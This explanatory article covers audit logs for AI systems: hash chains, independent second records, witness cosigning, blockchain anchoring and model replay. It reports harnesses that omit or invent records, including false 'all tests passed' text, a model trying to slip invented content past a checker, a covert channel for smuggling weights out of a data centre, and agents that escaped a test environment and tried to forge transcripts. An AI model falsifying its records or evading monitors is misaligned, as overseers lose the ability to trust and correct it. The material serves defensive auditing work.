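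Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't mention signatures or an outside verifier. Its wording doesn't support Sahu's argument that a format only its author can check could not satisfy the article. A system that logs to an ordinary text file on the pharmacy's disk records events automatically, even if the pharmacy can edit the file afterwards.

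The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also changed the dates from which Article 12 applies. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. The later date applies to the pharmacy's device if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A device already on the market by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

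The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, fine operators for supplying incorrect or misleading information, such as a forged log. But the fine deters forgery only if someone is likely to detect it, and Article 12 doesn't require the outside key or checkpoint that would make detection likely.

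## Completeness: why a second record is needed

With an outside key and an outside checkpoint, the auditor can catch the pharmacy replacing an answer, but not leaving one out. Suppose the software on the counter never passes the answer about 8 grams to the signer. The log then holds four records, and the checkpoint a third party kept that morning also gives a length of four. Every step of her program passes because nobody altered a record.

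A log is complete if it contains every event of a stated kind. The kind has to be stated because a log can contain every answer shown on the screen and still lack answers that the model produced and the software discarded. *Auditable Agents* separates coverage, which is whether an action appears in the log, from fidelity, which is whether the log holds enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log that records a database query without its text or result has good coverage and poor fidelity.

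Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a company's files to answer employees' questions, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to show which files it read and for whom. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log recording the access, and that this could happen by accident. Zack Korman noticed the fault in early July 2025, according to Heise's *AI assistant*, and another researcher had disclosed it a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August but told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Because the missing entries were never written, a hash chain over the log would still have verified.

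### Two histories, one log

Zhao proves that inspecting the operator's own log can never rule out such a gap. The proof assumes two kinds of writer. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. This party may omit an action but never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge that record.

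A world is one possible history of the period, including all the records it left. A rule takes some of those records and returns a verdict on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose the pharmacy claims that its manager approved every order that the stock agent emailed last week. In the first world, the agent sent email a, for paracetamol, and email b, for bandages, and the manager approved both. In the second world, it also sent email c, for 500 packs of the sleeping drug, without approval, and never logged it. Both worlds produce the same chain:

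h_1 = H(h_0 || a)

h_2 = H(h_1 || b)

The signatures are also the same. A rule that reads only this log gets the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". This is Lemma 1: if two worlds give a sound rule the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule returns "undecidable" in both.

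Corollary 1 extends the result to any claim that all actions complied with a policy. If every world could gain a violating action without changing the independent records that a rule reads, then a sound rule never returns "supported". That verdict is wrong if the claim is false. If the claim is true, add one violating action that the audited party leaves out of its own records. The claim is now false but the records haven't changed, so Lemma 1 applies. The condition always holds for a rule that reads only the audited party's own records.

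Signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the submitted entries don't help (Corollary 3). An outsider who kept the checkpoint "length 2, latest hash h_2" would confirm it in both worlds, and a trusted counter in a chip would read 2 in both. A second copy of the log would have the same gap, so the auditor needs a second record of the same events, written by a party or component that the operator's logger cannot alter.

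| Evidence | Emails a and b sent | Emails a, b and c sent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Signatures, chain and outside checkpoint | Valid | Valid |
| Approval server's log | Approvals for a and b | Approvals for a and b |
| Mail gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |

It is generous to assume that the audited party never invents an action, but dropping that assumption wouldn't make the log more useful, because a party that can also invent entries could produce the same log from more histories.

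### Refuting a claim and supporting it

The gateway's entry for email c can disprove the pharmacy's claim. If the approval server's log is complete for the period and has no approval for c, the claim is false in every possible world with those records (Zhao, Proposition 1). As with the earlier email to a press address, the auditor needs only one authenticated exception.

To report an unapproved email as a violation, the auditor needs to know that the agent sent it and that no approval exists. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email stays "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. In a related example, the approval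 server lost an hour of its log when the firm moved its storage. The lost hour may have included the approval, so the auditor can't report a violation, but she can report the lost log.

To support the claim, she needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email, and she has to match every email in it to an approval. The approvals must also come from an independent record. If they appear only in the agent's log, the records could look the same even if the manager had approved nothing.

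A partial second record can therefore disprove a claim that something never happened, but it cannot prove one. One customer's photograph of the screen showing a higher dose could disprove the claim that the pharmacy's device never gave a dose above 4 grams, but a thousand photographs of correct answers would not establish it. Even a second writer that records everything that reaches it isn't enough if the agent can bypass it. Corollary 1 gives a necessary condition, and Zhao notes that a sufficient one requires more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

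The same test applies to the design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which produces an evidence record "complete by construction" for every decision. The design may well capture every decision that its own components make. To show that every action is in the log, the operator must also show that no action can happen without such a decision. An agent with another route to the supplier could act through it without leaving an evidence record. The pharmacy could apply the same idea by wiring its screen to display only answers that the chip has signed. The auditor would then have to inspect the wiring as well as the log.

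### Agents that write their own records

An agent's harness, the software around its model, runs tools for the model and also records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it and, in one case, also computed its checksum.

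A language model did this examination and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor also found no such record, and its verdicts matched the first model's in fifteen of sixteen cases. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one, so the result depends on the two models' verdicts. The examination covers only frameworks with public source code, which excludes Claude Code.

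Dai and colleagues tested the protection that a harness could most easily add, a hash chain over its own record. They gave one to the coding assistant aider and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it protected the record as the harness had written it.

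Omissions also occurred without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several together, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but its saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls, and 37 of the 412 calls were missing. Of these, 21 were simultaneous calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and 2 remain unexplained. An auditor would therefore see an orderly run with no trace of the missing calls.

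SWE-agent also dropped output from other models, though less often with Claude Sonnet 5 than with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. They could identify them only because they had kept a separate record of each run.

### How well readers notice a false record

A careful reader might not need the second record. Dai and colleagues took 115 records and, in each, removed one item, changed one or added something that never happened. They refined their method until a model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time, so the results apply to fairly careful alterations. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged the records without seeing the two versions together.

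| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but also raised a false alarm on two in five unaltered records. The models did better at identifying the software fault that the agent was working on, naming it in 74 to 91 percent of cases when given the record. They also overstated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude put this share at 87 percent of its citations, when it was actually 69 percent. Gemini put it at 96 percent, when it was 41 percent.

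Claude and DeepSeek also read aider's false records, along with honest ones from the same tasks. Asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones. Neither could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Both did much better on records with an invented paragraph, which Claude caught in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11, perhaps because the paragraph described a test run for which the record contained no output.

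Newer models may catch more of the alterations that leave an inconsistency. But no reader, however capable, can detect an omission that leaves no inconsistency from the record alone, because the record is identical to that of an honest run in which the missing event never happened (Lemma 1).

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed a second logger at those two points. One part recorded every request to the model and every reply, and the other recorded every process that started and every file that changed. The harness did not control the resulting ledger, which used a hash chain and timestamps from a public service.

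They then compared the two accounts in both directions. An item in the ledger but not in the harness's record is an omission, and an item in that record but not in the ledger is an invention or a changed entry. Financial auditors similarly trace outside documents into a company's books to test completeness, and Zhao recommends comparing agents' logs in both directions for the same reason.

The comparison exposed all 28 false records from aider. Two harder tests used altered records that the program read one at a time, without the originals:

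| Runs | Omissions found | Changes found | Inventions found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, driven by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, driven by GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |

The false-alarm rate in the first test is hard to interpret. A harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the ledger, so the program needs a list of exemptions. With only the exemptions Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they read the records and added more exemptions, it flagged 1. Most of the 37 were flagged for the same harmless reason. The ledger records model traffic, and it doesn't contain the last tool output of a run because the harness never sends that output back to the model.

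For the second test, they fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The program then reported no invented or changed text in any of the 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, and all of these omissions were calls that SWE-agent had really lost. Comparing 199 unaltered records with the ledgers of different tasks produced findings on every one, so the rules were not too lax to raise an alarm. In a later test of two more harnesses under the same rules, the program found 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms on 56 records.

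In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules tried 100 times to add invented content without being detected. The original check caught 65 of these attempts. In a second round, a repaired version caught all 50 attempts, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness that the original had passed.

Each logging point can also catch what the other misses. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced the output of a failing test with a passing one before either the model or the record received it. The model then repeated the false result, which also entered the part of the ledger that records model traffic. But the other part held the test program's exit code, a number showing that the test had failed. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

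These results come from five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. No outside record covers the prompts that a harness writes, and the ledger records only the exit code for the last tool output. Most importantly, the design assumes that the operator can be trusted and the harness may not be. If the pharmacy ran both the harness and the ledger, it could rewrite the ledger to match the log, and the comparison would be a self-check.

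The company that provides the model may keep its own copy of each call, which can serve as a second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the second test's runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, and those all matched. The pharmacy's device runs its model locally, so its auditor can't request copies from a provider.

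### Hashing traffic at the edge of a data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a second record for a case where the operator is the suspect. In its scenario, an international agreement requires a data centre's operator to show an inspector that it ran no undeclared AI workloads. The operator won't let the inspector read its data, and neither side trusts the other's chips.

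Their proposed device sits on every connection between the AI computers and the outside world. For outgoing traffic, it works as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, the operator could hide messages in those choices or in the timing.
2. It hashes the content of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the inspector.
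3. The operator stores the content itself.
4. The inspector later picks some of the hashes. The operator must send the matching content to a secure facility, which recomputes the hashes and checks the content against the declared workloads without showing it to the inspector.

In the last step, the facility would rerun the declared computation, which is a separate problem. The hashes already make it hard for the operator to omit traffic, because the inspector starts from what crossed the boundary and asks the operator to explain it. An undeclared transmission leaves a hash that matches no declared workload.

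Passive optical splitters remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. A splitter divides the light in a fibre into two beams that carry the same signal, without any computation. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can check that only correct hashes leave. The operator also controls the timing of those hashes, to stop the inspector's hardware from sending hidden messages. Another splitter lets the inspector check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

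The random numbers for the headers need similar care, because whoever chose them could use them as a code. Each side first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit:

r = r_operator XOR r_inspector

If either number is random and the other side committed without knowing it, the result is random too.

The inspector doesn't need to check every hash. If the operator has misreported a fraction p of the records, k random checks find at least one misreported record with probability

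P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks detect misreporting of 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent confidence, regardless of the total traffic. This supports a claim about most of the traffic, but not about every item. If one record in a million were false, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding one.

The design depends on the device being the only way for data to leave the building. Someone therefore has to monitor the building for hidden cables, radio signals and messages sent through power lines, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. They also don't address undeclared computers elsewhere or whether the declared work is allowed. A secret computation whose results stay inside the building produces no outgoing traffic to hash. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a second record of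 such work, based on the electric current a chip draws.

The largest known leak is through the AI outputs. Rerunning a model may not reproduce its output exactly, so the facility has to tolerate small differences. An operator could use these differences to encode about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation more exactly reproducible would shrink the leak. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, though most of its components are already on sale.

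### Cost, privacy and the second writer's honesty

The storage costs of keeping a second record are modest. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used needs about 1.08 times the space of the records it checks, although their version took 2.78 times because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. The logging added about a millisecond to each model call. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing data would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. Their estimate is based on wasteful transmission, with every token sent in its own 200-byte message.

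Finding someone to keep a second record may be harder than paying to store it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks those who deploy agents to protect their logs and make them tamper-evident. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordination layer responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent, and that may be the operator itself. Zhao proposes that standards require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

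Privacy is a stronger objection, because customers' medical details could also leak from a full second record of the pharmacy's questions and answers. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, which for the order emails might be the recipient and a hash of the attachment.

Hashes hide long texts better than short ones. If the second writer stored a hash of each dose on its own, anyone could hash "4 grams", "8 grams" and every other plausible dose, and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fast specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10^20 texts in a month. With 1,000 plausible choices for each token, that covers every text of six tokens (10^18 possibilities) and about half of those with seven (10^21). They therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together. The pharmacy could instead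 add a secret random value to each record before hashing it. This works less well for the data centre, because an operator who chose the random values could hide messages in them.

The last objection is that someone must then check the second writer. Zhao assumes that the second writer is accurate, but a real one may drop entries or collude with the operator. Still, an omission goes undetected only if both records lack the event. If each writer independently lost 1 percent of events by accident, both would lose the same event about once in 10,000. Collusion removes that benefit, so the second writer's interests matter as much as its equipment. The supplier of the sleeping drug is a good second writer for the pharmacy's orders because it keeps invoices to get paid. To help hide an order, it would have to forgo payment or falsify its own accounts.

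If a third writer checks the second, the third needs checking too, so the auditor eventually has to accept a trust root, something trusted without a further check. For the ledger of agent runs, this can be the model provider. For the data centre, it is the physics of a glass splitter and the guards around the building. The second writer's log also needs the same protection as the first against later changes and against a fork, in which the insurer and the regulator receive different versions.

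## Truncated and forked logs, and outside witnesses

A log can mislead a reader without containing a single altered record. Whoever keeps it, whether the pharmacy or the writer of a second record, controls where the file ends and who sees which version. With the five answers, this allows three kinds of cheating:

- Truncation removes records from the end. The pharmacy deletes records 3, 4 and 5 and hands over the first two with their original hashes and signatures. This takes no key, so a temporary employee with access to the file could do it.
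- Rollback returns the log to an earlier state and continues from there. The pharmacy restores a backup made after the second answer, repeats the paracetamol question until the device answers 4 grams, and lets the device sign new records 3, 4 and 5.
- A fork keeps both continuations. The regulator gets the log with 8 grams and the insurer gets the one with 4 grams.

An honest pharmacy also rolls back its log when it restores a backup after a disk failure, so a rollback needs an explanation but doesn't prove fraud.

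The verification script passes all of these files. It checks record 2 using only the records up to that point, and nothing in them indicates that a third record ever existed. *BioFirewall*'s documentation states that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a truncated log looks like a complete but shorter one. Its verifier can therefore take a latest hash and an entry count from an outside source. But the released software doesn't include a place to keep them, so whoever installs it has to find one.

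Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) found the same limit when they tested a logging system for AI agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They deleted an event at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain exposed nine of the deletions but missed the deletion of the last event, because no later event linked back to it. A Merkle tree over each batch of events exposed that deletion because the stored tree still included the event, but an attacker who rebuilt the tree would have removed that evidence. Neither the chain nor the tree detected any of ten forks.

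An auditor can keep checkpoints of her own, but they help only if they are recent enough, and they may not help against a fork at all:

| What the pharmacy does | Auditor kept nothing | Auditor kept a checkpoint at length 2 | Auditor kept a checkpoint at length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the log to two records | Passes | Passes | Detected |
| Rolls back to two records and adds three new ones | Passes | Passes | Detected |
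| Forks the log, but always shows her the same version | Passes | Passes | Passes |

She could detect the fork only by comparing checkpoints with the other readers or by relying on someone who sees the checkpoints meant for all of them.

### How a witness checks a checkpoint

A witness does this comparison in advance. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from the community project C2SP, describes the exchange. Suppose the pharmacy keeps its log as a Merkle tree, and a witness last signed its checkpoint at length 3, with the root r_3. After the fifth answer, they take these steps:

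1. The pharmacy signs a checkpoint with length 5 and root r_5. It sends this to the witness with the old length, 3, and the consistency proof between the two lengths.
2. The witness looks up the log's name and verifies the signature with a key it already holds for that log. It refuses if it doesn't know the log or the key.
3. The witness compares the old length with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the length it last signed.
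4. The witness uses the proof to rebuild both roots. It refuses if the first doesn't match the r_3 it signed earlier or the second doesn't match r_5.
5. The witness saves the new checkpoint and then returns a cosignature, which is its own signature on the checkpoint together with the time.

After this, the witness won't sign a checkpoint for two records, because the new length would be below the old one. It also won't sign one for a different log of five records, because the lengths would match but the roots would not. If the pharmacy added a sixth record to the rolled-back log, the consistency proof would fail. The witness may keep the rejected request as evidence, since two contradictory checkpoints signed by the pharmacy let anyone verify that the log was forked.

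A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds public logs of signatures, breaks a cosignature down into three claims: the witness has seen this tree published under the log's key; at the stated time, it was the latest tree the witness had seen from that key; and it contains every entry the witness has ever cosigned for that log.

The last claim holds only if the witness compares the old length and saves the new checkpoint in one indivisible operation. Suppose it does these in separate steps and last signed length 2. If the pharmacy sends requests for lengths 3 and 5 at the same moment, both can pass the comparison with 2. If the witness then saves and signs 5, then 3, its record ends up back at 3, so the pharmacy can replace the fourth and fifth answers and get a signature on the result.

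The protocol requires a witness to store only the latest checkpoint of each log, which takes little space. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual internet draft for private logs, recommends keeping every checkpoint because old ones can expose forgeries made with a stolen key.

### From Certificate Transparency to witness networks

Witnesses address a problem that Certificate Transparency left open. That system requires certification authorities to publish the web certificates they issue in logs, so that a website's owner can spot a false one. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that wasn't in a log. But a dishonest log operator could show the browser a version with the false certificate and the owner a version without it. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, Certificate Transparency identified this risk and called for readers to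 "gossip", meaning to compare the checkpoints they had received, but left the method to later work.

Gossip fails when a reader can't reach other readers. In June 2026, a contributor to Sigsum's mailing list gave the example of the San Bernardino iPhone, for which the FBI wanted Apple to write special software. A phone in the FBI's hands is isolated, so it can't compare checkpoints with anyone, but it could reject an update that didn't come with enough cosignatures.

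Syta and colleagues proposed this order in 2016, in a protocol for collective signing in which witnesses sign each checkpoint before any reader accepts it. NovaFabric uses their approach for its logs of AI-agent runs. Each customer has a separate log, and independent witnesses cosign its checkpoints.

Public witness networks are at an early stage. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small open-source ArmoredWitness devices that volunteers host for Google's TrustFabric team. In 2026 transparency.dev listed TrustFabric's newer cloud witnesses as staging versions, with a production version in preparation. The software company Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness is likely to have bugs. Geomys keeps the witness's keys in ordinary software, with disk encryption as the only added protection. The network operator IPng runs several more witnesses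 "as a courtesy", according to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, and promises to support its testing witness until December 2029.

Large logs have been slow to add witnesses. In 2025, the Sigstore project released a redesigned version of Rekor, its log of software signatures, and *Rekor v2 GA* announced that witnessing would follow soon. Sigstore has since decided to keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future, partly because the move to post-quantum signatures will force another incompatible change on users. Users can still choose version 2, so anyone who relies on Rekor for an AI log should check which version they use and whether witnesses sign its checkpoints.

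Apple uses a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs some iPhone AI requests on Apple's servers. The log lists the software that the servers may run, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server that attests to running listed software. The log contains no questions or answers, so it could help show which program was running but not what the model produced.

Cosigning is fast enough to be practical. A contributor to Sigsum's mailing list estimates that a log could collect entries for half a second and get enough cosignatures in the next half second, since a message takes under 150 milliseconds to travel from the US west coast to Europe and back. The pharmacy's device could show an answer immediately and get the checkpoint cosigned afterwards.

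### How many witnesses are enough

One dishonest witness can sign both versions of a forked log, so readers require signatures from several witnesses. KTH, the Swedish technical university, describes a demanding threat model for Sigsum in which the attacker controls the signer's key, the log and "a few (not too many)" of the witnesses.

Suppose there are n witnesses and a reader accepts a checkpoint only with k cosignatures. Two conflicting checkpoints then need 2k signatures between them. Only n witnesses exist, so at least

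2k − n

of them must have signed both. An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints. If more than f witnesses must have signed both and at most f are dishonest, the fork is impossible:

2k − n > f

With ten witnesses and seven required signatures, any two checkpoints share at least 14 − 10 = 4 signers. If three witnesses are dishonest, at least one shared signer is honest and won't sign conflicting checkpoints, so the log can't fork. Four dishonest witnesses make a fork possible. They sign both versions, and the pharmacy shows one version to three of the six honest witnesses and the other to the remaining three, so each version gets seven valid signatures.

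Requiring more signatures gives more protection against forks, but it also makes the log easier to block:

| Signatures required out of 10 | Witnesses that must have signed both versions | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that can be unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | None, and honest witnesses can be split | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

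Seven is a sensible choice for ten witnesses because the log keeps working if three of them are dishonest and refuse to sign.

The calculation assumes that all readers use the same ten witnesses. Suppose the insurer and the regulator each require seven signatures out of ten, but have only nine witnesses in common. The guaranteed overlap falls from four to three, so three dishonest witnesses are enough for a fork. If the two lists have no witness in common, a fork can succeed even when every witness is honest. A contributor to Sigsum's mailing list points out that the log can then show each group a completely different tree without anyone noticing.

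The calculation also counts each independent party once, however many keys it has. The 15 ArmoredWitness devices have separate keys and hosts, but transparency.dev counts them as a single "reputational unit" because TrustFabric backs them all. A reader who required signatures from ten of them would in effect be relying on one organization.

The same mistake can occur in software. sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore signatures, let users require evidence from several logs to protect against a compromised one. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), the library counted entries instead of logs, so someone who compromised a single log could forge enough entries to meet the requirement. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and lists version 1.2.0 as the fix. A verifier for a witnessed log therefore needs a test in which one witness signs seven times.

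### Genuine cosignatures on an old checkpoint

Even with ten honest witnesses, the pharmacy can try a simple way to truncate the log. The witnesses cosigned a checkpoint after the second answer, before the device gave the dangerous one. Weeks later, the pharmacy gives the auditor the first two records and that checkpoint. The signatures are genuine, and the records match the checkpoint.

Sigsum (2021) describes an attack on a monitor, a party that reads a log to look for suspicious entries. The log keeps giving the monitor the same old checkpoint, or updates that checkpoint very slowly. Meanwhile, an attacker adds a malicious entry and shows the victim a newer cosigned checkpoint that includes it. The victim accepts the entry, and the monitor doesn't see it until much later, if at all. Neither the log nor the witnesses have signed anything contradictory, so there is no misconduct to prove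 afterwards.

Sigsum proposed to fix this with a timestamp that witnesses check roughly. The C2SP protocol now requires a time in every cosignature, so the auditor can see that her checkpoint is weeks old. She also needs to know how recent it should be, so Mih's draft requires an operator who publishes checkpoints to declare a maximum interval between them. If the pharmacy has promised one every hour, even on quiet days, she can tell that a weeks-old checkpoint is not the latest.

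She could also ask the witnesses directly for the newest checkpoint they have signed. As of April 2026, the C2SP protocol had no agreed method for this. Its section on monitors is a note that they may need more cosignatures than other readers, and that witnesses may have to deal with monitors directly.

### Witnesses that the operator chooses or pays

The formula takes the number of dishonest witnesses as given, but an operator that picks the witnesses can influence that number, most simply by running one itself. Under Mih's draft, such a witness is only a replica and does not give the log witnessed status. Developers need a fake witness for testing, so the draft requires the fake witness's signatures to carry a marker that makes ordinary verifiers reject them.

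If the pharmacy's owner also controls four of the ten witnesses through other companies, the owner has the four signatures needed for the fork above. The readers therefore have to choose which witnesses to trust. C2SP's protocol supports this, because a reader ignores any cosignatures the pharmacy attaches from keys the reader doesn't already trust.

The pharmacy could also cheat by changing witnesses. A witness that has never seen a log starts from length zero and accepts the first checkpoint it receives. After the dangerous answer, the pharmacy could drop its old witnesses, roll back the log and have new witnesses sign it, and they would not detect the rollback. Starting a log under a new name has the same effect, even with the old witnesses. Readers should fix the log's name and witnesses in advance, and ask for an overlap period in which old and new witnesses sign the same checkpoints.

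Paying a witness threatens its independence less than paying an ordinary auditor does, because a witness only checks a proof and exercises almost no judgement. A witness that signs both sides of a fork also creates signed evidence against itself. But that evidence matters only if someone obtains both checkpoints, and a witness whose income depends on the pharmacy has a reason not to report a rejected request. A log that must work every day can't realistically rely on unpaid witnesses, given how many of today's witnesses are run as a courtesy or are staging versions. It would be better for the insurer and the regulator to pay them, or for operators to pay into a common fund that doesn't let any operator dismiss a witness.

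### Anchoring to a blockchain

Instead of arranging witnesses, an operator can store its latest hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this for *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their system groups events into batches, computes a Merkle root M_t for batch t, and links it to the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})

It then sends R_t and a pointer to the previous value to a small program on the blockchain, which stores them with the sender's address and the time. In the experiment with ten forks, comparing each forked log with these stored values revealed all ten forks.

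The blockchain keeps a record in place of the witnesses, but the program that stores the 32-byte values does not verify a consistency proof as witnesses do. Each reader therefore has to confirm that the pointers and records are consistent. If the same sender stores two values for one batch, readers accept the earlier one and treat the later one as evidence of misconduct.

The cost of storing the hashes depends mostly on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and estimated the fees from assumed prices. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, storing the hashes would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. At those prices, a pharmacy that stored one hash a day would pay about $2,500 a year on Ethereum or less than a dollar on the cheaper network. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer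 recent events unprotected. At one event per second, batches of ten would reduce the exposed period to ten seconds and raise the cheaper network's fee to $22.95.

They argue that only a public blockchain lets two organizations settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on an intermediary. This is an advantage when an agent from one company acts on behalf of another. But the readers still have to know which program and which sender's address belong to the operator. The pharmacy could store two different logs under two addresses, then give one address to the insurer and the other to the regulator. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators publish the address in a signed statement, but the readers would still have to check that they all received the same statement.

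The method also assumes that the blockchain stays available and doesn't reverse old transactions, that the operator stores its hashes on time, and that someone keeps the records. If the pharmacy loses the file, the hash shows that a log existed but can't restore it. If readers can agree on witnesses in advance, cosigning avoids the fees and checks consistency before anyone relies on the checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a log with agreed auditors may then be cheaper and simpler. A time-stamping service can't fully replace either method, because it would stamp both sides of a fork without comparing them.

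### What no witness checks

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes blockchain anchoring in response to an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Brömme, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and they also found attempts to forge, edit or delete the transcripts. Hashes stored outside the environment would have made it harder to rewrite messages the system had already recorded. They would not have helped with messages it never captured, and a compromised logger could have stored the hash of a harmless substitute for the real message.

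Witnesses have the same limitation, because they don't read the entries. According to transparency.dev, a witness for a log of device software can't tell whether an entry is legitimate software. Monitors have to check that. In Certificate Transparency, website owners have a strong motive to monitor the logs, since they want to find false certificates in their own names. A private log of medical questions has no such public readers. Under Mih's draft, the entries stay on the operator's machines, and a witness receives little more than the log's length, its latest hash and the proof.

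Mih says that a witnessed log establishes "completeness", meaning that nobody has removed an entry from the sequence the operator committed to. This is narrower than an auditor's sense of the word, because some events may never have entered the sequence. Mih also states that the draft can't rule out a second log that the operator never showed to anyone. Even ten cosignatures are not evidence that any entry is true.

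## Checking the output itself by rerunning the model

An auditor who has the model's weights can test whether the named model wrote "8 grams" or someone typed it, which neither the device's signature nor the witnesses' cosignatures can show. In this test, called replay, she runs the model on the recorded question and compares the result with the recorded answer.

A language model's answer can be checked by rerunning the model, because the answer is the result of a computation, and the same computation on the same inputs should give nearly the same result. Few other events in a log can be checked this way. Nobody can rerun last month's delivery, for example, to see whether it arrived.

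### Replaying the third answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token partly at random, favouring those with high logits. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. A record that supports replay must therefore include the seed, the complete input (including any instructions the customer never sees), a hash of the weights, the numerical precision, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

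Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the seed to score each logged token, a method they call Token-DiFR. They built it for a common way of picking tokens, in which the software adds random noise to each logit and takes the token with the highest total:

z_i = l_i + T × g_i

Here l_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise that the seed produces for that token. The verifier computes the same totals with her own copy of the model. The score of the logged token t is the amount by which it falls short of the winner:

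score(t) = max(z_i) − z_t

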